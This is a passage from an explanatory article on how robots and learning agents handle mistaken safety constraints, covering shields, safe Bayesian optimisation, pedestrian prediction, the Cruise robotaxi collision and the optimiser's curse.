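The demonstration used a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a mock factory. The robot had to take a cup to an assembly table when full and to a loading table when empty, while avoiding other objects. Three of the robot's assumptions failed during a single run.

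| What happened | Assumption that failed | Repair | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone moved to the table where the robot was going to put a block | The stone stays where it is | Put the block where the stone had been | 17.5 s |
| The cup became empty on the way to the assembly table | A full cup becomes empty only at the assembly table | Take the cup back to the loading table | 12.5 s |
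| A cone moved into a region that both of the robot's routes crossed | The cone stays where it is | Use new routes around the cone | 98.1 s |

The search for new skills took most of this time. All three repairs kept the robot's constraints in place. In the second case, for instance, a rule against carrying an empty cup into the assembly area stopped the robot from driving on.

One run with three staged failures shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. The robot also didn't have to cope with perception errors, because motion-capture cameras tracked the objects and a person typed in whether the cup was empty.

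The relaxed assumption is narrow because r specifies the position of every object. After the stone has moved once, the robot still assumes that it will not move anywhere else. A stone that kept moving would cause repeated violations, whereas a person would conclude after the first one that stones can move.

This kind of repair can't fix some failures. If the obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is already there, the two share a region, and no new skill can undo that. New skills are also useless if the robot's low-level controls can't carry them out reliably. And the monitor, like the water-tank shield, never reacts to an assumption that is too pessimistic, because a cone that stays still for years does not contradict the belief that it might move.

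### The condition behind a shield's proof

Similarly, a shield's safety guarantee holds only while the environment fits the model. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game between the agent and the environment. They merge all the states in which the environment has departed from the model into a single "paradise state," from which the agent always wins.

This is reasonable in a proof, since no shield could work in every conceivable environment, but it would not help a robot in a flooded building. An engineer could make better use of the paradise state as an alarm, because reaching it proves that the model is wrong.

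The shield's other guarantee, that it blocks no more than it must, also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues justify blocking an action by constructing an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action could lead to a violation. The real environment may be a different one where the action is safe. A designer who worries about leaving something out will make the model broader, so it will include more of these dangerous environments and the shield will block more actions.

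### Shields that learn about their environment

Designers can avoid building in a mistaken value by leaving unknown quantities open and letting the agent measure them. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove that a shield is safe for any bounds on these quantities, provided that the true values lie within the bounds. The agent then narrows the bounds as it works.

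One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. Let B be the strongest braking command, θ_low a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ. The train can then count on slowing down at a rate of at least θ_low B − φ_high. At position x and speed v, it can stop in time if

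x + v² / (2(θ_low B − φ_high)) ≤ e.

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, B is 1 metre per second squared and φ_high is 0.1. If θ_low is 0.6, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 and the shield must reserve 400 metres for stopping. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.9, the rate becomes 0.8 and 250 metres are enough.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being false. The designer sets a "safety budget," the total acceptable chance of failure, and every update uses part of it. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop changing, but the shield continues to work. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones and obtain overly optimistic bounds.

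Feng and colleagues also define an environment as compatible with a shield if, for some values of the unknown quantities, the model correctly describes every change the environment can undergo and the measurement errors follow the stated distribution. In a compatible environment, an agent that starts in a safe state with true bounds stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the safety budget.

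If the unknown quantity is constant, learning about it can only loosen the shield. The method requires this because a measurement that tightened the shield could reclassify the train's current state from safe to unsafe. If the quantity varies along the track, as slope does, the shield can tighten again. Suppose the slope's effect on the train's acceleration can change by at most 0.0005 metres per second squared for each metre of track. Over the 100 metres after a measurement, the bound worsens by 0.05 metres per second squared, and the shield becomes stricter until the train measures the slope again.

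Designers therefore need to know which quantities are really constant. If the train's brakes wore out after θ_low had reached 0.9, new measurements would point to a lower value, but the shield would keep the tightest bound it had found. It would then be too lax, still reserving 250 metres when the train might need 400. This would not contradict the theorem, because a train with worsening brakes is not a compatible environment.

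The researchers tested the method in simulation against agents with no shield and agents with a fixed shield, whose bounds never improved. Higher scores are better.

| Task | No shield | Learning shield | Fixed shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular track, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
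| Train on regular track, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Agents with either kind of shield never crashed. The learning shield recovered about half of the reward lost with the fixed shield on the hill, and most or all of it on the other tasks. At the river, the robot didn't know where the bridge was. With the learning shield, it learned to approach the water, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge, but with the fixed shield it could not learn the task.

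The aircraft task depends on an assumption about how another aircraft will behave. The shield treats the other aircraft as hostile until its movements show that it is following the standard collision-avoidance rules, and then permits gentler manoeuvres.

### The freezing robot

Robots that move among pedestrians also need assumptions about what people will do. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the "freezing robot problem". When a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops, even though there is usually a path it could take.

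An obvious explanation is that the robot's predictions are too imprecise. When a robot predicts each pedestrian's path separately, its predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend. If each step of the prediction adds an independent error of 10 centimetres, the typical error after 25 steps is 50 centimetres, and the areas where pedestrians might be soon grow to cover the floor. Several researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise.

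Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows every pedestrian's path. For example, three people might walk abreast towards a hospital robot, evenly spaced across a corridor 3 metres wide. If each person is 50 centimetres wide, they leave four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, which are too narrow for a robot 50 centimetres wide. But if two neighbours each moved 7 centimetres aside, as people normally do, the robot could pass between them.

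The planner wrongly assumes that pedestrians never make room for the robot. Its predictions of how people move may be accurate when the robot is absent but wrong when it is present. The robot may stop as a result, or it may crash, as in one cafeteria test where a robot that expected no cooperation hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Trautman's solution is to predict the robot's and pedestrians' paths together, assuming that everyone adjusts a little to avoid a collision. He tested several planners over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. Predicting people's paths separately was meant to be cautious, but a planner that did so was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

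But expecting people to cooperate is also an assumption about the environment. Someone looking at a phone may not step aside, and a robot that counts on those 7 centimetres will then drive into them. The assumption worked well with the dining hall crowd, but it might not work as well in a ward full of patients with walking frames.

### How much to trust a prediction about people

A robot can hedge by checking how well its predictions are doing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a model in which people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals:

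P(u | x) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u)).

Here Q measures how well action u in state x serves the person's assumed goal, and β measures confidence in the model. If β is high, the model predicts the best-scoring action almost every time, while if β is 0, every action is equally likely. The robot updates its estimate of β as it watches the person move.

Suppose a confident version of the model gives a 90% chance that a nurse will step towards the door at each moment, while an unconfident version gives 50%. The robot starts out 90% sure that the confident version is right. If the nurse then steps away from the door three times, the confident version gave this a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, and the unconfident one gave it 0.5³ = 0.125. The robot's probability for the confident version becomes

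(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125) ≈ 0.07.

The robot now allows for many more paths and keeps further away from the nurse. It doesn't need to identify why its prediction failed. The nurse might, for example, be walking around a spill that the robot's sensors missed. When the nurse becomes predictable again, the robot can return to a more direct route. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses faster hardware for this kind of calculation. In a dense crowd, however, low confidence has the same effect as vague predictions, and the robot may freeze again.

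Another approach is to prepare for the worst that people might do, within limits. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, treat the robot and a person as opponents in a game. The robot chooses its actions u to keep a cost J low, and the plan assumes that the person will respond with whatever actions w make it highest. Without a limit on w, a drone would do little except flee from people. The designer therefore sets a number λ and considers only actions close to the predicted ones, ŵ:

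minimise over u the maximum over w of J(x, u, w), where ‖w − ŵ‖² ≤ λ.

If λ is close to 0, the robot relies on its prediction, and if λ is very large, it plans for almost anything. In simulations with one to ten people, raising λ reduced collisions but lengthened journeys. The researchers also gave the robot wrong models of people, who might ignore, avoid or follow it. The robot generally collided least often when its model matched the person's behaviour. When it expected people to follow it, it tended to prioritise keeping away from them over reaching its goal.

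In a study with 24 participants, a drone circled a room while each person walked about collecting Lego bricks. With the new method, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often than with an existing game-based method, and it flew no fewer circuits. Participants also said they felt safer. These results support the algorithm but don't show how to choose λ, which is still the designer's guess about how far people will depart from the prediction.

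### The Cruise collision

All these methods assume the robot perceives its surroundings roughly as they are. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour, before stopping again.

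Cruise explained the error in a recall notice to the US road safety regulator the following month. After a collision, its software either kept the car still or moved it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. The software wrongly classified this one as a side collision, so the car pulled over.

The pull-over rule had a sensible purpose, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another accident. But it relied on the assumption that a car could move after this type of collision without hurting anyone. That may be true of most scrapes along the side of a car, but it was false when a person was under the car.

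The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car had detected the pedestrian before the impact but then lost track of her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its side cameras, but the software did not recognise that she was there. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

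A monitor like the one on the Stretch robot would probably not have helped. It compares the designer's assumptions with the robot's record of events, and the car's record contained a side collision and no pedestrian under the car, so nothing in it contradicted the assumption. A better check would have measured how certain the car was of the collision type and tested whether a pedestrian it had been tracking a moment earlier could have disappeared.

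California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the collision, and Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software that detects collisions, and said that with the new version the car would have stayed where it was. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Staying still is the better choice when someone may be under the car, but a rule to stop whenever the software is in doubt would itself assume, wrongly, that a stationary car is always harmless. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions and held up traffic.

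## Why can a mistaken constraint survive the agent's own experience?

A hospital robot may work next to a dry corridor for a year without learning that the floor is dry. Its model may be unable to learn from the evidence, or the ban may prevent the robot from collecting any.

### A prior of zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

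Let H be "the floor is dry at night." Suppose a moisture sensor by the corridor door reads "dry" on 90% of nights if the floor is dry and on 10% if it is wet. Each dry reading multiplies the odds of H by 9. A robot that starts with a prior of one in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999, assigns H a probability of 42% after three dry readings and 98% after five.

If the prior is zero, the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever the evidence, so the posterior stays at zero even after a thousand dry readings. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice against such priors "Cromwell's rule," after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

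A robot that gives zero prior probability to its constraint being wrong has to explain contrary readings some other way. If it starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the sensor is stuck on "dry," and each night's dry reading multiplies the odds of that by 10, then after five nights it is 99% sure that a working sensor is broken, and it still holds its false belief.

A hard constraint has the same effect on the robot's behavior as a prior of zero. The ban applies whether the robot's probability for a dry floor is 0.1% or 98%, so the robot acts as if it had ruled out a dry floor in advance. But a robot with a non-zero prior can still learn that the ban is probably mistaken, and could tell someone. A designer who is sure of a rule should therefore build that certainty into the rule, not the robot's model.

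### Evidence that the constraint keeps out

Without a sensor by the door, the robot can learn about the corridor only by going in. Under the ban, none of its 14,600 trips a year provides evidence about the corridor floor, so a prior of one in a thousand is unchanged at the end of the year.

The robot would need less than two nights to collect the missing evidence. A wet floor causes a fall on 10% of trips, so each trip without a fall multiplies the odds of a dry floor by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After 66 such trips, the robot would assign about equal probability to a dry floor and a wet one.

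Mistakes that make a constraint too strict therefore tend to last longer than mistakes that make it too lax. A robot that wrongly believes the corridor is wet stays out and doesn't discover its mistake, while one that wrongly believes it is dry goes in, falls and learns that the floor is wet.

A constraint can also prevent an agent from learning about actions the constraint allows. In *CHEQ-ing the Box*, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to polish a curved workpiece with steady force and speed. Safety limits kept the tool inside a box around the workpiece, restricted its tilt, and capped its speed at 0.5 metres per second and its force at 25 newtons. Breaking any limit ended the attempt.

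A standard learning program, which explores by moving at random, failed to learn the task under these limits. In its first 300,000 steps, it covered less than half of the task, even though the limits allowed the whole polishing path. Without the limits, the same kind of program learned to polish, but it failed more than 6,000 times, counting at most one failure per attempt.

The researchers' own method, CHEQ, combines the learning program with a simple conventional controller that can already roughly follow the path. The controller mostly directs the movement at first, and the learning program takes over as its predictions become more certain. With the limits in place, this version polished slightly better than the unrestricted one and failed only 56 times. The team then trained a real arm the same way, and it polished well after eight hours and five failures.

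Nothing suggests that these limits were mistaken, and the guided program succeeded under the same limits. So when a constrained agent fails to learn, better guidance may be enough. But guidance helps only if good behaviour is possible within the constraint. The hospital robot, for example, can't learn that the corridor floor is dry from a controller that never enters the corridor.

### Shields that the agent's data can change

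The train with the learning shield, described above, could measure its brakes on any safe stretch of track. Many other risks show up only when the agent takes the risky action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that has to learn about such risks while the agent is already working.

The designer tells the program which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. As the agent acts, the program counts how often each action leads to each outcome. It uses these counts to calculate an interval for each probability, which is narrower when there are more observations. A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a formal model, then works out how safely the agent could continue after each action. By default, the shield permits an action if the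 agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest one and any within one percentage point of it. The program rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes (attempts at the task).

Suppose the data give an interval of 10% to 30% for an action's risk of disaster, and the designer accepts at most 20%. A robust shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

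If the true risk is 15%, the robust shield is too strict, and it may stay too strict. Narrowing the interval to between 10% and 20% would take roughly four times as many trials, because the width of such an interval is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. But the agent can't run more trials if the shield blocks the action. The robust shield treats an action that the agent has hardly tried the same as one that has proved dangerous. The optimistic shield lets the agent collect the missing data, but if the true risk is 28%, the agent does so by taking an action the designer would have forbidden.

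Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all available actions, including blocked ones. This is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital would presumably want a person to approve such trials.

They tested the method in five simulated environments:

- an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random
- an ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it
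- an agent crosses a field of sinkholes to reach one of several goals
- an agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous road that pays more
- an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, which may drag it in

Each version of the method was run 100 times and compared with an agent that had no shield and with one whose shield was built from the true probabilities. In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many safety violations during training as the shield built from the true probabilities. But the agent with the learned shield could explore less freely, and in the gravity environment it earned much less reward as a result. The figures are for the final policies.

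| Shield in the gravity environment | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, rebuilt every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| Learned, rebuilt every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned, rebuilt every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |

When the program rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes, the default, the agent was about as safe as with the true probabilities but earned less than half the reward. Rebuilding the shield more often reduced the reward further, perhaps because an early shield restricts the agent before it has seen much. In the sinkhole environment, however, the agent earned most when the program rebuilt the shield every 500 episodes.

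The researchers also tried restricting random exploration to permitted actions. The agent then generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough, but in the ant and gravity environments the agent missed better ones.

The aircraft results are more surprising, because there the robust shield did not produce the safest policies. The agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. The worst case on that route then looked better than the worst case on routes the agent had barely tried, so the shield kept the agent there even though a safer route may have existed. In the end, about 8% of the episodes were unsafe. A shield that assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar can therefore reduce safety as well as reward.

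The agent's data cannot correct some of the designer's beliefs. The program estimates probabilities only for the outcomes on the designer's list, so an outcome missing from the list keeps a probability of zero, however often it happens. The designer also decides how far ahead the shield looks. In the environment with two roads, each road takes 100 steps. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road.

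Another way to avoid the problem is to collect the data before building the shield. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield from earlier runs or from a simulator. The shield keeps the agent safe with high confidence and becomes less restrictive as the number of samples grows. It can't prevent the collection of the data it depends on, because those data don't come from the agent it restricts. But someone must already have tried the risky actions or have a simulator that models them correctly.

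### Searching outwards from a safe setting

Engineers face a similar problem when they tune a machine by trying out settings, some of which could do damage. Bayesian optimisation can find good settings in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next setting. In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a version that tries only settings it can show to be safe with high probability.

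SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe. After each trial, the model gives every setting x an estimated score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings already tried. SafeOpt calculates a cautious estimate,

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β σ(x),

where β determines how cautious it is. It then adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if, for some setting x already in the set,

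ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Here h is the lowest acceptable score, and L is the most the score can change per unit of distance. Next, SafeOpt finds the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one whose score is most uncertain.

Suppose the hospital robot is looking for a faster safe speed. Its score is its distance from an obstacle when it stops, which must not fall below 0. At 1 metre per second, the estimate is 30 centimetres with an uncertainty of 2 centimetres, and each extra 0.1 metres per second can reduce the distance by at most 10 centimetres. If β is 3, the cautious estimate is 24 centimetres, so the robot may try speeds up to 1.24 metres per second. If β is 16, the cautious estimate is −2 centimetres, and the robot cannot add any new speed to the safe set.

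SafeOpt's safety therefore depends on β, and β depends on an assumption about how sharply the unknown score can vary. The usual measure is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions made by adding up copies of a standard bump. If the bumps have heights α₁, α₂ and so on and are centred at x₁, x₂ and so on, the norm ‖f‖ is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

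where k, the overlap between two bumps, is 1 if they have the same centre and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose a function equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the settings are far apart, with an overlap of 0.1, bumps of height 1.1 and −1.1 are enough and the norm is about 1.5. If they are close together, with an overlap of 0.9, the bumps nearly cancel, so their heights must be 10 and −10. The norm is then √(100 + 100 − 180), or about 4.5. A sharp change needs a large norm.

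The engineer has to supply an upper bound on this norm before the first trial, and β is calculated from it. This works rather like assigning a prior of zero to every function that varies more sharply than the bound allows. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody knows how to derive such a bound from realistic engineering knowledge. As far as they could tell, every earlier implementation had avoided the problem by setting β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which gives up the mathematical guarantee.

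The experiment measured the effect on 100 artificial functions that all had a true norm of 10, and each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times per function. The versions with a norm bound were supposed to keep the chance of an unsafe trial below 1%. The final score shows how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold (0%) to the best possible result (100%).

| What the algorithm assumed | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, for the worst function | Runs that never started | Final score |
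|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, with no norm bound | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm at most 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm at most 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm at most 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the bound set too low, the average rate of unsafe runs looks acceptable, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times the algorithm's guaranteed maximum. An engineer has one particular machine to tune, so the average can hide the risk they face. With the bound set too high, two thirds of the runs never got started. Even with the correct bound, 30% never did, which helps explain why people preferred to guess a smaller β.

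An unsafe trial may eventually expose a bound that is too low, though only after the damage is done. If the bound is so high that the search never starts, there are no new results that would show the error. Choosing a very large bound to be safe is therefore a poor solution, and engineers also have little sense of what "very large" would mean for this quantity.

### Replacing the assumed bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on quantities that engineers understand better. Their algorithm, LoSBO, keeps the slope limit L, which SafeOpt already uses, and adds a limit E on the size of measurement errors. After measuring a score y at x, it adds x′ to the safe set if

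y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall faster than L allows, so x′ must be safe if both limits are right. The statistical model now only helps to choose among safe settings, so an error in the model may slow the search but won't make it dangerous.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final score of 90.90%. However, the researchers calculated each slope limit from the function itself and added 10%, so the algorithm always had a correct limit that was only slightly too high. The experiment shows how LoSBO performs with good engineering knowledge, but the researchers did not test how often engineers have such knowledge.

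*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests getting the slope limit from physics or detailed simulations, and says practitioners must judge it case by case. Estimating it from trials on the machine would be circular, because those trials would already have to be safe. A wrong slope limit is as dangerous as a wrong norm bound. Suppose the hospital robot measures a stopping distance of 30 centimetres at 1 metre per second, with an error of at most 4 centimetres. Under the old slope limit, speeds up to 1.26 metres per second count as safe. If the floor is slippery and the true limit is twice as high, a robot moving at that speed could need 26 centimetres more room to stop than it has.

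Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the slope limit and the size of the errors are usually unknown too. They keep the norm but estimate it from the data as the search proceeds. The obvious estimate, the norm of the model's current fitted curve, tends to be too low because a curve through a few points usually looks smoother than the real function.

PACSBO therefore trains a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the fitted one and from how densely the algorithm has sampled. It then checks the prediction by generating many random functions that fit the data. The prediction passes if it is at least as high as the average norm of these functions plus a statistical margin. If the prediction keeps failing, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor the user chose in advance.

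In one simulation, the true norm was 2, but SafeOpt and PACSBO both started with settings suited to a norm of about 0.4. SafeOpt could not revise this assumption and ran unsafe trials, while PACSBO raised its estimate and stayed safe. When both started with overly cautious settings, PACSBO explored faster. PACSBO also tuned two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum, with no failures in 15 trials.

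This method still assumes, without being able to check, that the random functions have, on average, at least as high a norm as the true one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially if the true function is very sharp, there are few samples, and the user has allowed only small bumps in the random functions. A mistake is also most dangerous under these conditions, because the next trial may land just past a sudden drop that the data have not revealed.

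A third remedy makes no assumptions about how the unknown safety function behaves. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents an algorithm that keeps the share of unsafe trials within a limit the user chooses, which must be greater than zero. The algorithm adjusts its level of caution based on the results. If the safety measurements are noisy, it stays within the limit with a probability that the user also chooses. With a limit of 5%, up to five trials in a hundred could be unsafe. That might be acceptable in a factory if an unsafe trial only spoils a part, but not in a hospital if each one means a collision with a patient.

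## How can an agent tell whether the constraint or its own model is wrong?

Suppose the hospital robot again has a moisture sensor by the corridor door, and one night the sensor reads "dry." Either the ban rests on a false belief or the reading is wrong. To judge which is more likely, the robot needs to know what fraction of such constraints are mistaken and how often its readings are right. Suppose 5% of such constraints are mistaken, a figure the hospital might know from reviewing old rules, and the robot's readings are right 90% of the time.

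Out of 1,000 such constraints, 50 would be mistaken and 950 correct. The robot would correctly read "dry" for 45 of the 50 and wrongly read "dry" for 95 of the 950. The constraint would be mistaken in only 45 of the 140 cases with a "dry" reading, or 32%. A robot that broke the ban after one "dry" reading would be wrong about two times in three, even though its sensor is right nine times in ten.

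More readings change this quickly if they are independent, because each one multiplies the odds by 9, as before.

| Independent "dry" readings | Odds that the constraint is mistaken | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 2 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 3 | 729 to 19 | 97.5% |

The starting figure also matters. If only 1% of such constraints were mistaken, three readings would give 88%.

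### Readings that share a fault

"Right 90% of the time" can mean that every sensor makes a random error on one reading in ten. It can also mean that one sensor in ten has faulty wiring and always gives the wrong answer. In the second case, the sensor will repeat its first answer whether or not that answer is right, so the probability stays at 32% even after a thousand readings.

Real sensors are usually in between. Suppose a sensor that is wrong one night has an 80% chance of being wrong the next. If its overall error rate is still 10%, a sensor that is right one night has about a 98% chance of being right the next. A second "dry" reading multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2, so the probability rises from 32% to 37%, instead of the 81% it would reach if errors were independent.

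The robot would learn more from a source that fails for different reasons than it does, such as a camera, the cleaners' timetable or a nurse who has just walked through. A second robot with the same sensor and software would add little, since it probably has the same faults.

### The optimiser's curse

So far the robot has considered a single ban that happened to be in its way. An agent that instead searches its constraints for ones worth breaking will tend to find those that only seem worth breaking because its own model is wrong.

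Suppose an agent has 100 constraints, all of them correct, and would lose 1 unit by breaking any of them. It estimates the gain from breaking each one. The estimates are correct on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. About 16 of the constraints will then appear to be worth breaking. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 units, so if the agent breaks the constraint with the highest estimated gain, it will expect to gain about 1.5 units but will actually lose 1.

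*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the estimated value of the best-looking option tends to be too high, even when every estimate is unbiased. If someone chooses the best-looking of three equally good options, the overestimate averages 0.85 standard deviations. It is smaller when the options really differ. For options one standard deviation apart, the paper reported an average overestimate of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) raised to 0.54 after correcting a mistake in the simulation.

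*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a choice based on an overestimate need not be bad. Someone who must pick one of three options may well pick the best and merely expect too much of it. But an agent with a constraint can also obey it, so overestimating the gain from breaking the constraint can change whether the agent breaks it, as well as how disappointed the agent will be.

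Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose the agent knows that the true gain from breaking a constraint averages −1 across constraints, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its estimates are noisy enough that it should move each one four fifths of the way back to −1. An estimated gain of 1.5 then becomes an expected loss of 0.5, so the agent obeys the constraint.

This works only if the agent knows how large its model's errors are. A model may be right on average and still overestimate some options, and an agent searching for the highest value will find those. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that when the model is misspecified, this effect can persist even with unlimited data.

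An agent's model is especially likely to overrate forbidden actions, because the constraint has probably left the agent with little data about them. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars that plan with a learned model of the world, notes that a planner that maximises predicted value is drawn towards options the model overrates, typically ones its training data do not cover.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how much damage such a search can do. At each step, simulated robots generated many possible plans, scored them with a model trained on people's preferences, and acted on a weighted average that favoured the best-scoring plans. A harder search gives more weight to the top scores. In one task, an arm had to open a drawer, using a scoring model trained on 300 comparisons between pairs of video clips. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest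 search, but never with harder ones. Without any search, the starting policy, which imitated scripted demonstrations, opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

Across the tasks, the scoring models still agreed with 75% to 97% of the preference labels held back for testing. They were accurate on ordinary comparisons but not on the plans the search selected. These robots were choosing plans, not constraints to break, but the same problem applies to the hospital robot's 90%. If engineers measured it on a random sample of floors, it may be too high for the floors where the robot has found a promising reason to break a rule.

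Bakshi and Bose got the safest results by measuring the scoring model's errors on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and limiting the search accordingly. On the drawer task and one other, this kept 86% to 94% of the original policy's performance. In their tests the simulator supplied the correct rankings, but a working robot would need a person to rank the pairs. In that case, the method could not detect a bias that the person and the scoring model share.

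### What the designer had in mind

The robot cannot learn from more floor readings why the designer closed the corridor. The wording of the rule can help if the robot also knows what situation the designer wrote it for.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has grass and dirt paths in mind, so she writes a reward that leaves out lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into any lava it encounters.

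Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are thinking of:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β V(w̃; w*, M̃)).

Here w̃ is the written reward, w* is the true reward, and M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind. V measures how well the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃ would score under w*, and β measures how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

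Alice's environment contains no lava, so she is equally likely to write the same reward whether her true reward penalises lava or ignores it. Her written reward therefore leaves the robot uncertain about lava. If the robot plans for the worst plausible reward, it goes round the lava. The same reasoning helps when two sensors always agreed in Alice's environment but disagree later. The robot can't tell which sensor she meant to rely on, so it heads for a target that both detect.

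In simulation, this method kept the robot out of lava more often than following the written reward did, even when the robot had no sensor for lava. Both approaches did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three kinds Alice knew. The classifier could label lava as a target, which misled a robot that followed the written reward. The new method had to work from the classifier's output, which made it harder to infer where the reward was uncertain.

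Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied rewards, so applying their method to constraints extends it. The robot would ask which purposes could have led a sensible designer to write the ban, given what the hospital was like then. The designer may have cared only about falls, or may also have wanted to let patients sleep. Either way, the designer would have written the same ban when the floor was wet every night, so the robot can't tell from its wording which is true. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% probability that falls were the only concern. Even if three independent readings have raised the probability that the corridor is dry to 97.5%, the probability that it is both dry and free of other objections is only 0.975 × 0.8 = 78%.

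The extension also applies to lax constraints. A designer who believed the cleaners worked at night had no reason to forbid the corridor at noon, so the lack of a noon ban isn't evidence that the corridor is safe then.

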